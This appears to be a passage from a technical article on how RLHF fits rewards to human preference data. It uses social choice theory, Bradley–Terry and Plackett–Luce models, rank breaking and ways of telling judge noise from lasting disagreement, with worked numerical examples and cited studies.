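In Population 1, half the judges want bluntness, half want praise, and the mixed reply (B) is everyone's second choice. In Population 2, the blunt reply (A) is everyone's second choice, perhaps because the fans of praise find the mixed one insincere. A developer who wants a reply that nobody ranks last should pick B for Population 1 and A for Population 2. If the data doesn't link comparisons made by the same judge, the two populations look identical, so no method can choose correctly for both.

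The problem also arises without ties. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example in which A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by two to one. This happens if judges split equally among the rankings A > B > C, B > A > C and C > A > B, so that each answer is the first choice of a third of them. It also happens if two thirds rank A > B > C and one third rank C > B > A, so that nobody puts B first.

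Pooled pairwise comparisons supply too few numbers to determine what share of a population holds each ranking. Three answers have 6 possible rankings, so describing the population takes 5 numbers (the sixth share is whatever remains), but the comparisons supply only 3, one for each pair. Four answers have 24 rankings, which take 23 numbers, and the comparisons supply 6. Ten answers take more than 3.6 million numbers, and the comparisons supply 45. Full rankings from each judge would supply all the numbers needed.

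### Which voting rules need more than comparisons

In *Condorcet Social Choice Functions* (1977), Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules by the information they need. C1 rules need only the majority's preferred answer in each pair. C2 rules also need the size of each majority. C3 rules need information that isn't in the pairwise tallies. The table applies five well-known rules to the two populations.

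| Rule | How it chooses | Class | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copeland | Most head-to-head majorities won | C1 | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Borda | Highest average win rate | C2 | Three-way tie | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | The ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise judgments | C2 | All rankings tie | All rankings tie |
| Plurality | Most first choices | C3 | A and C tie | B and C tie |
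| Instant runoff | Repeatedly drops the answer with the fewest first choices | C3 | Drops B | Drops A |

A developer using plurality or instant runoff must therefore collect more than anonymous comparisons. First choices are enough for plurality, but instant runoff also requires knowing which remaining answer each judge would support after one is eliminated.

An analysis of a real election suggests that the missing part can be large. Persi Diaconis's *A Generalization of Spectral Analysis with Application to Ranked Data* (1989) studies the 1980 presidential election of the American Psychological Association, in which more than 5,000 voters ranked all five candidates. It splits the ballot counts into components. One component describes how often voters put each candidate in each position. Another describes which pairs of candidates they put in neighboring or matching positions, beyond what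 those frequencies would predict.

The component for pairs was the larger of the two. Voters tended to group candidates 1 and 3 together and candidates 4 and 5 together, a pattern that Diaconis connected with the division between academic and clinical psychologists. Changing this component would leave every head-to-head result the same, so pairwise tallies carry no information about it. The example shows that the lost information can describe the main division in a population, though voters in a professional election may be more divided into camps than people who judge chatbot answers.

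### Majorities and unanimous judgments

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two tests from social choice theory to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires X to get a higher reward than Y if every judge prefers X to Y. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

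A fit that can give each answer any reward passes the first test, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score. It fails the second test, as in the poem example. Ge and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, a wide family of fitting procedures, including Bradley–Terry, fails both tests.

A small version of their construction shows how a fitted model can contradict a unanimous judgment. Answers P, Q and R have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a near-copy whose first feature is 0.01 lower. R's copy, R′, also has a slightly higher second feature, giving it the features (−0.01, 0.005). Suppose 60% of judges value the two features at 1 and 3, and 40% value them at −1 and 0. Everyone then prefers R′ to R. But most comparisons are between answers that are far apart, where 60% of judges prefer P to Q and Q to R. The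 best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights for all the comparisons are about 0.27 and 0, so the model gives R′ a slightly lower reward than R. This mistake barely worsens the fit because R and R′ have almost the same features.

In practice, reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, but cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer families of models. Ge and colleagues offer a replacement that passes both tests. It starts from the Copeland rule and considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. This requirement has to be explicit because, as they also prove, no linear rule can guarantee unanimity from majority preferences alone.

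Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, reply that these failures are less common in practice than the theory suggests. Developers usually collect at most one label for each pair of answers, so every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%. The fit then gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. Developers with several labels per pair can get the same result by replacing them with the majority vote. This follows from the Borda derivation. When every win rate is 0% or 100%, an answer's average win rate is the share of head-to-head contests it wins, so the Borda and Copeland rules agree.

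For the poem, taking majority votes would put A first, as 60% of judges want, but a 51% majority would count as much as a 99% one. With only one label per pair, the winner depends on who happened to label which pair. If a different random judge labels each pair of poem replies, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24% of the time. The guarantee of Xiao and colleagues applies to the labels in the dataset, and with so few labels per pair, the winner in the dataset may not be the winner in the population.

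### Why comparisons don't reveal the average reward

A developer might instead want the answer with the highest average reward across judges, so that strong preferences count for more than weak ones. The previous section showed that when all judges share a reward, their mistakes can reveal how far apart two answers' rewards are. But Shirali and colleagues prove that when judges' rewards differ, even unlimited comparisons aren't enough to rank answers by average reward without some information about who made each one.

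Their example concerns summaries. Three equally large groups follow the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time because two groups out of three prefer it in each comparison. It therefore has the highest Borda score. The win rates would be the same if everyone shared a single reward that put the medium summary ahead by 0.013, and in that case it would be the best, so the win rates alone can't show whether it is.

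We could tell the two cases apart if we knew which labels came from the same person. Suppose each judge compares the medium and long summaries twice, with independent mistakes. If everyone shares a reward, about 25% of judges pick the medium summary both times. With the three groups, about 36% do, because two of the groups consistently lean toward it. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same judge to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and then to approximately correct the training objective. Recovering the separate groups of judges requires further assumptions or data.

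If one judge from each group labels every pair, training only on the unanimous cases recovers the average reward exactly. This works because the odds that all the judges prefer X, relative to all preferring Y, depend only on the sum of their reward gaps. In an experiment with simulated groups, this method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% of test cases. However, it wastes a lot of data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any training objective of this type that recovers the best policy directly must ignore every case in which the judges disagree.

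When the best average can't be guaranteed, distortion measures how bad the outcome might be. It is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the chosen policy, in the worst case among all rewards that fit the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report bounds that Gölz and colleagues proved for rewards between 0 and 1. The bounds depend on η, which represents how consistent judges are in the Bradley–Terry formula. For large η, standard training without a penalty for leaving the starting policy has a distortion of at least about η and at most on the order of η². No method that sees one anonymous comparison per judge can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. If this approximation holds at η = 20, even the best method could end up with a tenth of the best achievable average.

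More consistent judges make the guarantee worse. When judges are very inconsistent, their chance of preferring an answer rises nearly in proportion to its reward advantage, so averaging their choices nearly averages the reward gaps. Highly consistent judges reveal only which answer they prefer. The guarantee covers the worst case, and ordinary data may lead to much smaller losses.

### Training without a single reward

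Some methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, don't reduce the comparisons to one reward. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the answer that more judges prefer. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. For the three-way cycle, this policy gives each reply a third of the time. For the original poem judges, it always gives A, the Condorcet winner. According to results that Halpern and colleagues survey, Nash learning also achieves the lowest possible distortion, about η/2. But in Populations 1 and 2, where every comparison is a tie, every policy wins exactly half the time, so the method provides no basis for choosing among them.

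*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) shows that Nash learning can also make an answer less likely when a judge ranks it higher. The paper tested Nash learning on OpenAI's CoVal dataset, in which an average of about 17 people ranked four answers to each of 1,399 prompts. In one case, a single judge moving an answer up lowered its probability from 59% to 45%. The paper proves that this can't happen with full rankings if the penalty for leaving the starting policy is at least 1/8. The original Nash learning experiments used a penalty of 0.008.

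Holliday and colleagues found a different problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Moving an answer up in a judge's ranking never lowers its probability under DPO, but adding a judge who ranks it first can. In one CoVal example, this cut the answer's probability from 87% to 27%. At DPO's usual setting, 14–20% of the prompts where one judge could make a noticeable difference showed a failure of this kind. The result is surprising because researchers often equate DPO with the Borda rule, but only the order of the fitted rewards matches that rule. The final probabilities also depend on the sizes of the gaps between rewards and on the starting policy.

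Another goal is to give each answer about as often as people would choose it first. Populations 1 and 2 show that comparisons don't determine those shares, but Kim and colleagues observe that they do limit them. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to B, so A's share of first choices can't exceed its win rate against B or any other answer. Their method takes an answer's lowest win rate as its upper limit and makes the answer's probability proportional to that limit. For the original poem judges, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C, which happen to match the true shares of first choices. In Population 1, every limit is 50%, so each answer gets a probability of one third, although half of the judges rank A first and nobody ranks B first. A's probability is then two thirds of its share of first choices, and Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can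 guarantee more than two thirds with three answers.

Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. When 60% of judges prefer one of two answers, a method that always picks the Condorcet winner never picks the answer the other 40% prefer. Kim and colleagues measured this trade-off with rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people. Standard training picked movies that beat a random choice 78% of the time, but it never picked some people's favorites. The proportional method's picks beat a random choice 60% of the time, and each movie's chance of being picked was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first. Developers can adjust the method to get results in between.

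## Fitting a reward to rankings and picks from a list

Full rankings keep information that pooled comparisons lose, but fitting a reward to them requires a model of how a judge produces a ranking. The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge fills the list from the top, choosing a favorite from all the answers, then a favorite from those that remain, and so on. Each answer has a weight equal to exp(reward). At every step, an answer's chance of coming next is its share of the total weight still available. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, give the probability of a whole ranking as the product of these chances. For m answers with weights w₁ to wₘ, listed from best to worst, it is:

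P(ranking) = w₁/(w₁ + … + wₘ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₘ) × … × wₘ₋₁/(wₘ₋₁ + wₘ)

Suppose a chatbot gives three explanations, A, B and C, of why the sky is blue. Their weights are 4, 2 and 1, which correspond to rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0. For the ranking A, B, C, A must be picked first (4 out of 7) and then B from the remaining two (2 out of 3), so the ranking's probability is 8/21, or 38%. The table gives all six rankings.

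| Ranking | Calculation | Expected number in 105 rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 4/6 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 2/6 | 5 |

### More precision, but the same reward

If the model holds, rankings and comparisons lead to the same reward. A is above C in 84 of the 105 rankings and below it in 21, which matches the 4-to-1 odds that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a direct comparison. Doubling every weight adds 0.69 to every reward and leaves the table unchanged, so rankings don't determine the zero point either.

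A ranking carries more information per judgment, though less than the number of pairs suggests. A ranking of nine answers implies 36 pairs, but they are not independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. When all the answers have equal rewards, a ranking of K answers is as informative as 2 × (K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) separate comparisons spread evenly over the pairs. The table compares this with asking only for the best answer and with splitting the ranking into all its pairs before fitting.

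| Answers in the list | Pairs implied | Value of the best pick alone | Value of the ranking, fitted whole | Value of the ranking, fitted as pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 1.3 comparisons | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking of nine into pairs therefore wastes about an eighth of its information. A more serious mistake is to treat the 36 pairs as 36 independent judgments when calculating the margin of error, which gives a margin only a little over half the true size.

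Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyze rewards that are a weighted sum of d fixed features. For lists of a given length, they prove that the error of both fits shrinks at least as fast as √(d/n), where n is the number of lists, not the number of pairs. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many lists. Their upper bound on the whole-list fit's error also grows with the square of the list length, but they attribute this to a loose proof. With enough data, the whole-list fit is more precise than the other. In their simulations, its advantage was larger with lists of nine answers than with lists of four.

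Longer lists don't solve the problem of answers that rarely appear in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible answers in which choosing the one with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in average reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. They propose choosing by a cautious estimate instead, which lowers the estimated reward of answers with little data.

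### What rankings reveal when the model fails

Populations 1 and 2 from the previous section both split 50–50 on every comparison, so fitting a Bradley–Terry model to either one gives all three replies the same reward.

With a Plackett–Luce fit to the full rankings, the developer can see that the populations differ. The fit puts B ahead of the others by 0.35 in Population 1 and A ahead by 0.35 in Population 2. In each case the top reply is the one that nobody ranks last. That doesn't make it the right choice, since nobody ranks it first either.

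The rankings also show that the model fails. In Population 1, the best fit predicts that 17% of judges will rank the replies A, B, C and 17% will rank them C, B, A, but the true figure for each is 50%. Pairwise comparisons from the same population fit equal rewards perfectly, so they don't reveal the problem. A developer who sees this misfit in the rankings can fit several reward functions at once, and *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that ranked top-three lists can be enough to identify two.

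### Loss functions from search engines

The pointwise, pairwise and listwise methods of learning-to-rank differ in their loss, the penalty that training minimizes. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* describes pointwise losses as regression or classification on one document at a time. Regression penalizes the squared difference between a document's predicted score and its label. Among pairwise methods, RankNet uses the Bradley–Terry penalty, log(1 + exp(−gap)), where gap is the preferred document's score minus the other's.

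RankNet gives every pair the same importance. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) describes how, as a result, correcting one mistake can create another. If the right order is a, b, c, d and the program ranks them a, c, b, d, correcting the mistake means raising b's score, which can lift b above a. Equal importance also means that an error at the bottom of the page counts as much as one at the top, although users mostly look at the top.

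LambdaRank addresses this by multiplying each pair's adjustment by how much swapping the two documents would change a measure of the list's quality. A common measure, normalized discounted cumulative gain, awards points for relevant documents, with fewer points for those further down the list. If three documents have relevance grades of 2, 1 and 0, swapping the top two lowers this measure from 1 to 0.80, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.96. LambdaRank therefore weights the top pair almost six times as heavily.

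As Burges, Ragno and Le point out in *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, such measures depend only on the order of the scores. LambdaRank's scores are therefore not estimates of a reward. A search engine needs only the order, and in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, Burges (2010) reports that a combination of rankers from this family won a track of Yahoo's 2010 competition. But training a policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

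Among listwise methods, ListMLE uses the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability as its loss, so the ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.97 with the weights above. ListNet requires a number for each answer rather than an order. It converts these numbers into probabilities of coming first and penalizes predicted probabilities that differ from them. If a developer has only an order and makes up the numbers, say 3, 2 and 1, the gaps between the fitted rewards will depend on those made-up numbers.

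| Method | What it minimizes | When it recovers the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pointwise regression | Squared error of each answer's score | Judges use the scale in the same way |
| RankNet | Bradley–Terry penalty over pairs | The Bradley–Terry model holds; otherwise the order follows Borda scores, if all pairs are equally common |
| LambdaRank | No simple formula; it adjusts RankNet's updates to favor the top of the list | Labels contain no mistakes; there is no general guarantee with noisy labels |
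| ListNet | Mismatch between given and predicted chances of coming first | The numbers supplied are in the right order |
| ListMLE | Negative log of the ranking's Plackett–Luce probability | The Plackett–Luce model holds |

All five can recover the order if the labels contain no mistakes and the model is flexible enough. But when the rankings are perfectly consistent, widening the gaps between rewards always lowers the penalty in RankNet and ListMLE, so the fitted gaps depend on when training stops.

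### Turning lists into pairs

Many training programs accept only pairs, so developers often convert lists into pairs, which is called rank breaking. A breaking method is consistent if the fitted rewards approach the true ones as the data grows. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) proves that, under Plackett–Luce, a method is consistent only if the odds that one answer beats another, among the pairs the developer keeps, equal the ratio of their weights. The sky example shows which choices of pairs meet this condition. Each entry gives the odds that the better answer wins, counted from the 105 rankings.

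| Pairs kept from each ranking | A against B | B against C | A against C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First against each of the others | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Second against third | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| First against second | 1.67 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Neighbors (first–second and second–third) | 1.72 | 1.84 | 2.75 |
| First against last | 3.33 | 2.4 | 8 |

Keeping only the best and worst answers doubles the odds of A against C. The only rankings that still count as a win for either are A, B, C, which happens 40 times, and C, B, A, which happens 5 times. The developer has thrown away the rankings that place A and C next to each other, where C does better.

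This error doesn't show up in the fit. Since 3.33 × 2.4 = 8, Bradley–Terry weights of 8, 2.4 and 1 reproduce the remaining pairs perfectly. The fitted rewards are in the right order, but the gaps between them are too large. If a policy starts with the three explanations equally likely and β is 1, it should give A 57% of the time, but with these rewards it gives A 70% of the time.

Tang and Feng observe that many academic studies have a reward model score several answers and then keep only the highest and lowest. The 8 to 1 figure doesn't apply directly to a reward model that always gives the same scores, because its rankings contain no random mistakes. None of these ways of breaking up the list would then recover the gaps, but the developer already has them in the scores.

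In *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) give a complete rule for choosing pairs under Plackett–Luce. A developer who pairs an answer with any answer ranked below it must pair it with all of them. Each position records a choice from the answers that remained, and pairing the chosen answer with every rejected one preserves that choice. Leaving some out selects pairs according to how later choices went. For normally distributed random errors, they prove that only the full set of pairs is consistent. Using all pairs is therefore safer when the type of error is uncertain, though the curve fitted to the pairs must still match the errors.

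Incomplete rankings need more care. Suppose judges say only which of the three explanations is worst. Recording that each of the other two beats it would give the wrong odds between A and C, 5.8 to 1, because C is last 64 times in 105 and A is last 11 times. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, accept pairs only for an answer whose exact position is known and which has at least one answer below it, so "C is worst" yields no usable pairs. The developer would instead have to fit the total probability of all rankings that put C last, which takes a lot of computation for long lists.

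Khetan and Oh also recommend dividing each pair's weight by the number of answers below the chosen one. In a list of six, the winner's five pairs count for a fifth each and the fifth-placed answer's single pair counts fully, so every pick has the same total weight. In simulations with ranked top lists, this matched the accuracy of the whole-list fit and beat equal weighting. They also found that squared error was inversely proportional to the total number of ranked positions, but that lists ranking only the top gave much less accurate rewards for the worst items. A developer who wants to know how bad the worst answers are should ask about lower positions too.

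Two consistent methods should agree given enough data, so a lasting disagreement suggests that the model is wrong. Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared methods on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The all-pairs method did at least as well as the whole-list fit on simulated data but worse on the sushi data, which they attribute to Plackett–Luce fitting the sushi data poorly. However, they treated the whole-list fit to all 5,000 rankings as the truth, so the comparison doesn't establish which method was closer to people's actual tastes.

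### When the rest of the list affects the choice

Plackett–Luce assumes that adding an option leaves the relative odds of choosing the others unchanged. This assumption is known as Luce's choice axiom, or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the model, if people choose A twice as often as B when C is on the list, they also do so when C is removed.

This assumption fails when the list includes a near-copy of an option. Suppose half of the judges prefer a technical explanation (T) and half prefer a simple one (S). The developer then adds T′, a reworded version of T. Judges who like technical explanations now split their first choices evenly between T and T′, so T and T′ get 25% each and S still gets 50%. The odds of T against S have changed from 1:1 to 1:2. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which commuters treat two buses of different colors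 as the same option.

The reward then depends on how the developer uses the lists, even though every comparison is a 50–50 split:

| Data used | Fitted reward of S relative to T |
| --- | --- |
| All pairs | 0 |
| First choices only | 0.69 higher |
| Full rankings with Plackett–Luce | 0.25 lower |

The full rankings favor the technical explanations because judges who prefer them rank both above S. Near-copies can also change the result of pooled voting. A later section covers this problem and methods for grouping similar answers.

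A decoy causes a different failure. If the developer adds a version of T that is clearly worse than T but not clearly worse than S, people may choose T more often than before. Psychologists call this the attraction effect. It contradicts Plackett–Luce and every other model in which each judge scores every answer separately, with some random error, and picks the highest. In these models, adding an answer can't make people pick any of the existing answers first more often.

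Pairwise comparisons can't test the independence assumption because it concerns what happens when a third option appears. A Bradley–Terry model fits the 50–50 comparisons of T, T′ and S perfectly and predicts that each will get a third of first choices from a list of all three, but S gets half. The simplest test is to collect choices from both pairs and triples of the same answers and check whether the odds between any two answers change.

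Such changes can reveal which answer people would choose after careful thought. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) assumes that a person deliberates with a fixed probability and then picks the best option, and otherwise chooses quickly by Luce's rule. In one example, people deliberate 20% of the time, and the best option, x, has little immediate appeal, so they choose it only 40% of the time against either y or z. When z joins x and y, the odds of x against y rise from 2:3 to 11:12. This rise alone doesn't show that x is better than y, because under this model it would also happen if z were the best option and x the worst. The developer has to look at all three pairs. Here the odds of x against z also rise when y joins, and only the best option gains against both of the others. In this model, choices from pairs and triples together are enough to recover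 the deliberate ranking, but pairs alone are not. A correct but dull answer could be in the same position as x, though this inference depends on the model's assumption about how people think.

Lists also create problems that pairs largely avoid. A judge who skims a list of nine long answers could easily miss some of them. Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, studies people who don't consider every option. She shows that with three or more options, the same choice shares can be compatible with opposite rankings unless attention satisfies restrictive balance conditions. With two options, weaker conditions are enough to recover the ranking, though the share that separates "better" from "worse" may no longer be 50%.

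### Training language models on ranked choices

Tang and Feng trained two small open language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, directly on picks from lists, without first fitting a separate reward model to those picks. They generated several answers to each prompt and had an existing reward model rank them. They compared training on pairs, on the best answer, and on the top two answers in order.

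Researchers have tried both Plackett–Luce and Mallows-RMJ as models of choice. Mallows-RMJ uses only the order of the answers, and each answer's chance of being picked first is a fixed fraction of the chance of the answer ranked just above it. If that fraction is one half, answers A, B and C, ranked from best to worst, win 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of first choices, exactly as with Plackett–Luce weights of 4, 2 and 1. If B is removed, Plackett–Luce keeps the odds of A against C at 4 to 1, while Mallows-RMJ lowers them to 2 to 1 because C is now only one place below A. Mallows-RMJ therefore drops the assumption that the odds between two answers are independent of the other answers on the list, but it also assumes that judges' mistakes carry no information about the sizes of the gaps in reward.

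The table gives results for Llama. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often another AI model, acting as judge, picks the trained model's answers over a reference model's. The length-controlled figure adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
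| DPO (pairs) | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Plackett–Luce, best answer | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best answer | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Tang and Feng conclude that training on the top two answers generally works better than training on the best answer alone. Mallows-RMJ improved on all three measures, but Plackett–Luce improved only on Arena-Hard, by 0.2 points. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the format, since Mallows-RMJ trained on pairs had higher raw win rates than Plackett–Luce trained on the top two. Adjusting for length also removes most of the advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval. On Gemma, the top-two method beat DPO by 3.7 points before the adjustment and lost by 2.4 points after it.

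These experiments show that a training method can use ranked lists, but not that people can supply good ones. Tang and Feng stopped at the top two because they expected longer rankings to contain more errors, but didn't test this. A reward model ranked their answers, so fatigue could not have caused errors in the rankings as it might with people.

### Tired judges and careless lower ranks

Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options at once, because people can hold only a limited amount in mind. Even on a short list, a judge may choose the best answer carefully and rush through ranking the rest.

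Suppose judges pick their favorite explanation of the sky with weights of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, then order the other two at random. If a developer counts every pair in these rankings, the odds of A against C fall from 4 to 1 to 2.5 to 1, and the odds of B against C fall from 2 to 1 to 1.33 to 1. The answers stay in the same order, but the gaps between them shrink, especially among the weaker answers. Pairing only the first choice with each of the others still gives the correct odds, so in this case the developer would do better to discard the lower ranks.

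The damage is worse if judges leave the remaining answers in the order shown on screen. If B always appears above C, the odds of B against C become 6 to 1. If C always appears above B, C seems better than B, at odds of 2.5 to 1. Shuffling the answers for each judge turns this bias back into random error, so the gaps still shrink but the order is right again.

Plackett–Luce predicts the same odds at every step, so a developer can look for carelessness by estimating the odds separately from first choices and from later ones. When the lower ranks are random, the choice between second and third gives even odds for every pair. Near-copies and decoys can also make the odds differ between steps, so it helps to show some judges B and C on their own. If B then wins by 2 to 1, the judges can tell the two answers apart, and the even odds came from the way they filled in the list.

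## Telling noise from disagreement and finding groups of judges

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a birthday message to a colleague. Message A is funny, message B is warm, and judges split 50–50 between them. At least three kinds of population would produce this split. Every judge might be torn, picking A on some days and B on others. Half the judges might always want humor and the other half always want warmth. Or the judges might have no preference and click at random because the form has only two buttons.

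If judges are torn, a developer can treat their wavering as noise. If they form two camps, the developer should offer the camps different messages, and if nobody has a preference, either message will do. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many the developer collects. Any test that uses only such labels to decide between two of the cases will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

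The developer can solve the problem by asking some judges the same question again and adding a "no preference" button to the form.

| Population | Two different judges disagree | One judge gives two different answers | Judges who press "no preference" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone is torn | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two certain camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

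A developer needs both repeated questions and the button to tell the three populations apart. Repeated questions separate the two camps from the other populations, and the button separates the last population from the first two.

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If A wins 70% of the time, every judge might have a preference, or 40% of judges might prefer A while the other 60% choose at random.

### Measuring how much of the disagreement lasts

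Define a judge's lean as the chance that the judge picks A minus the chance that the judge picks B. It runs from −1 to 1. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement by the variance of this lean across judges, which is 0 if everyone leans the same way by the same amount. They prove a simple formula:

disagreement between judges − disagreement within a judge = ½ × lasting disagreement

For example, suppose half the judges pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time. Their leans are 0.6 and −0.6, so the variance of the leans is 0.36. Two different judges picked at random disagree 50% of the time. A judge who answers twice gives different answers 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The difference between these two rates is 0.18, which is half of 0.36.

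Estimating this for a single question takes many repeats. If 100 judges each answer twice, the margin of error on the 32% is about nine percentage points. The formula also holds for averages, so a developer can estimate the average over a whole dataset with only three answers per question, two from one judge and one from another.

The formula assumes that a judge's two answers are independent. A judge who remembers the first answer and repeats it will seem more certain than they are. If every undecided judge did this, the population would look like two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Leaving a few weeks between the answers would help, though a preference that changed in that time would then count as noise.

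Saravanan and colleagues also assume that people without a preference choose each answer equally often. Suppose instead that 40% of judges have no preference and always click the message on the left, which is A, while the rest split evenly. A then wins 70% of the time, although it is no more popular than B among judges with a preference. Shuffling the positions would fix this, but it wouldn't help if the judges without a preference always picked the longer message. A "no preference" button avoids the problem by letting these judges say so.

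With a single button, developers still can't tell whether a judge found the messages equally good, felt unable to compare them, or refused to answer. Separate buttons would distinguish these reasons. Developers can also train on such labels instead of discarding them. For example, *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include ties.

Lasting disagreement can also have several causes. Two judges may want different things or have read the instructions differently, and repeating the question won't show which.

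All the experiments in the paper use judges simulated with the same constructions as its proofs. With 512 forced choices per question and up to 64 labels of each additional kind, only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably identified the right response in all three cases. These results confirm that the formulas work when their assumptions hold, but they don't show how much of the disagreement in real datasets is lasting or whether real judges meet the assumptions.

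### Linking one judge's answers to different questions

Repeats can show that judges differ on a question, but not whether the people who want humor in one message also want it in another. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four birthday messages. A and B are well written, one funny and one warm, and C and D are clumsy, again one funny and one warm.

| | First half of the judges | Second half of the judges |
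| --- | --- | --- |
| Population X | A, B, C, D | B, A, D, C |
| Population Y | A, B, D, C | B, A, C, D |

In Population X, half the judges always prefer humor and the other half always prefer warmth. In Population Y, every judge switches preference when the writing is clumsy. A developer could serve Population X with a funny model and a warm model, but neither model would suit anyone in Population Y.

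If judges rank only three messages at a time, the two populations give identical results. Given A, B and C, half the judges in each population rank them A, B, C and half rank them B, A, C. The results for the other three lists also match. Judges disagree only about A against B and C against D, and no list of three contains both pairs, so the developer never sees how one person decides both.

In Population X, everyone who picks A over B also picks C over D, but in Population Y, nobody who picks A over B picks C over D. A ranking of all four items separates the populations because it links one judge's choices on both pairs. Two separate comparisons would also be enough if the developer uses a judge identifier to record that the same person made them.

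### How many answers the lists need

Real judges make mistakes, so researchers usually model groups with a mixture of Plackett–Luce models. Each group has its own rewards and makes up some share of the population. The probability of a ranking is the average of its probabilities in the groups, weighted by each group's share.

The usual way to fit a mixture is expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates how likely each judge is to belong to each group, given the current rewards. The second refits each group's rewards, weighting each judge by that probability. Suppose there are two equally large groups. The first prefers A to B and C to D, each at odds of 2 to 1, and the second has the opposite preferences at the same odds. A judge who picks A and C is four times as likely to belong to the first group as to the second, so 80% of that judge's weight goes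 to the first group.

This procedure returns as many groups as the developer asks for, whether or not the data determine them. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove that recovering k groups in general requires rankings of at least 2k items. They also prove that four items are always enough for two groups, and conjecture that 2k items are enough for larger k.

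Their construction gives an example with two groups of judges and three messages, A, B and C. Every judge finds B and C equally good, and the groups differ only in how often they rank A first.

| | Smaller group | Larger group | A comes first | A comes second | A comes last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population V | 30% of judges, who rank A first 80% of the time | 70% of judges, who rank A first 40% of the time | 52% | 29% | 19% |
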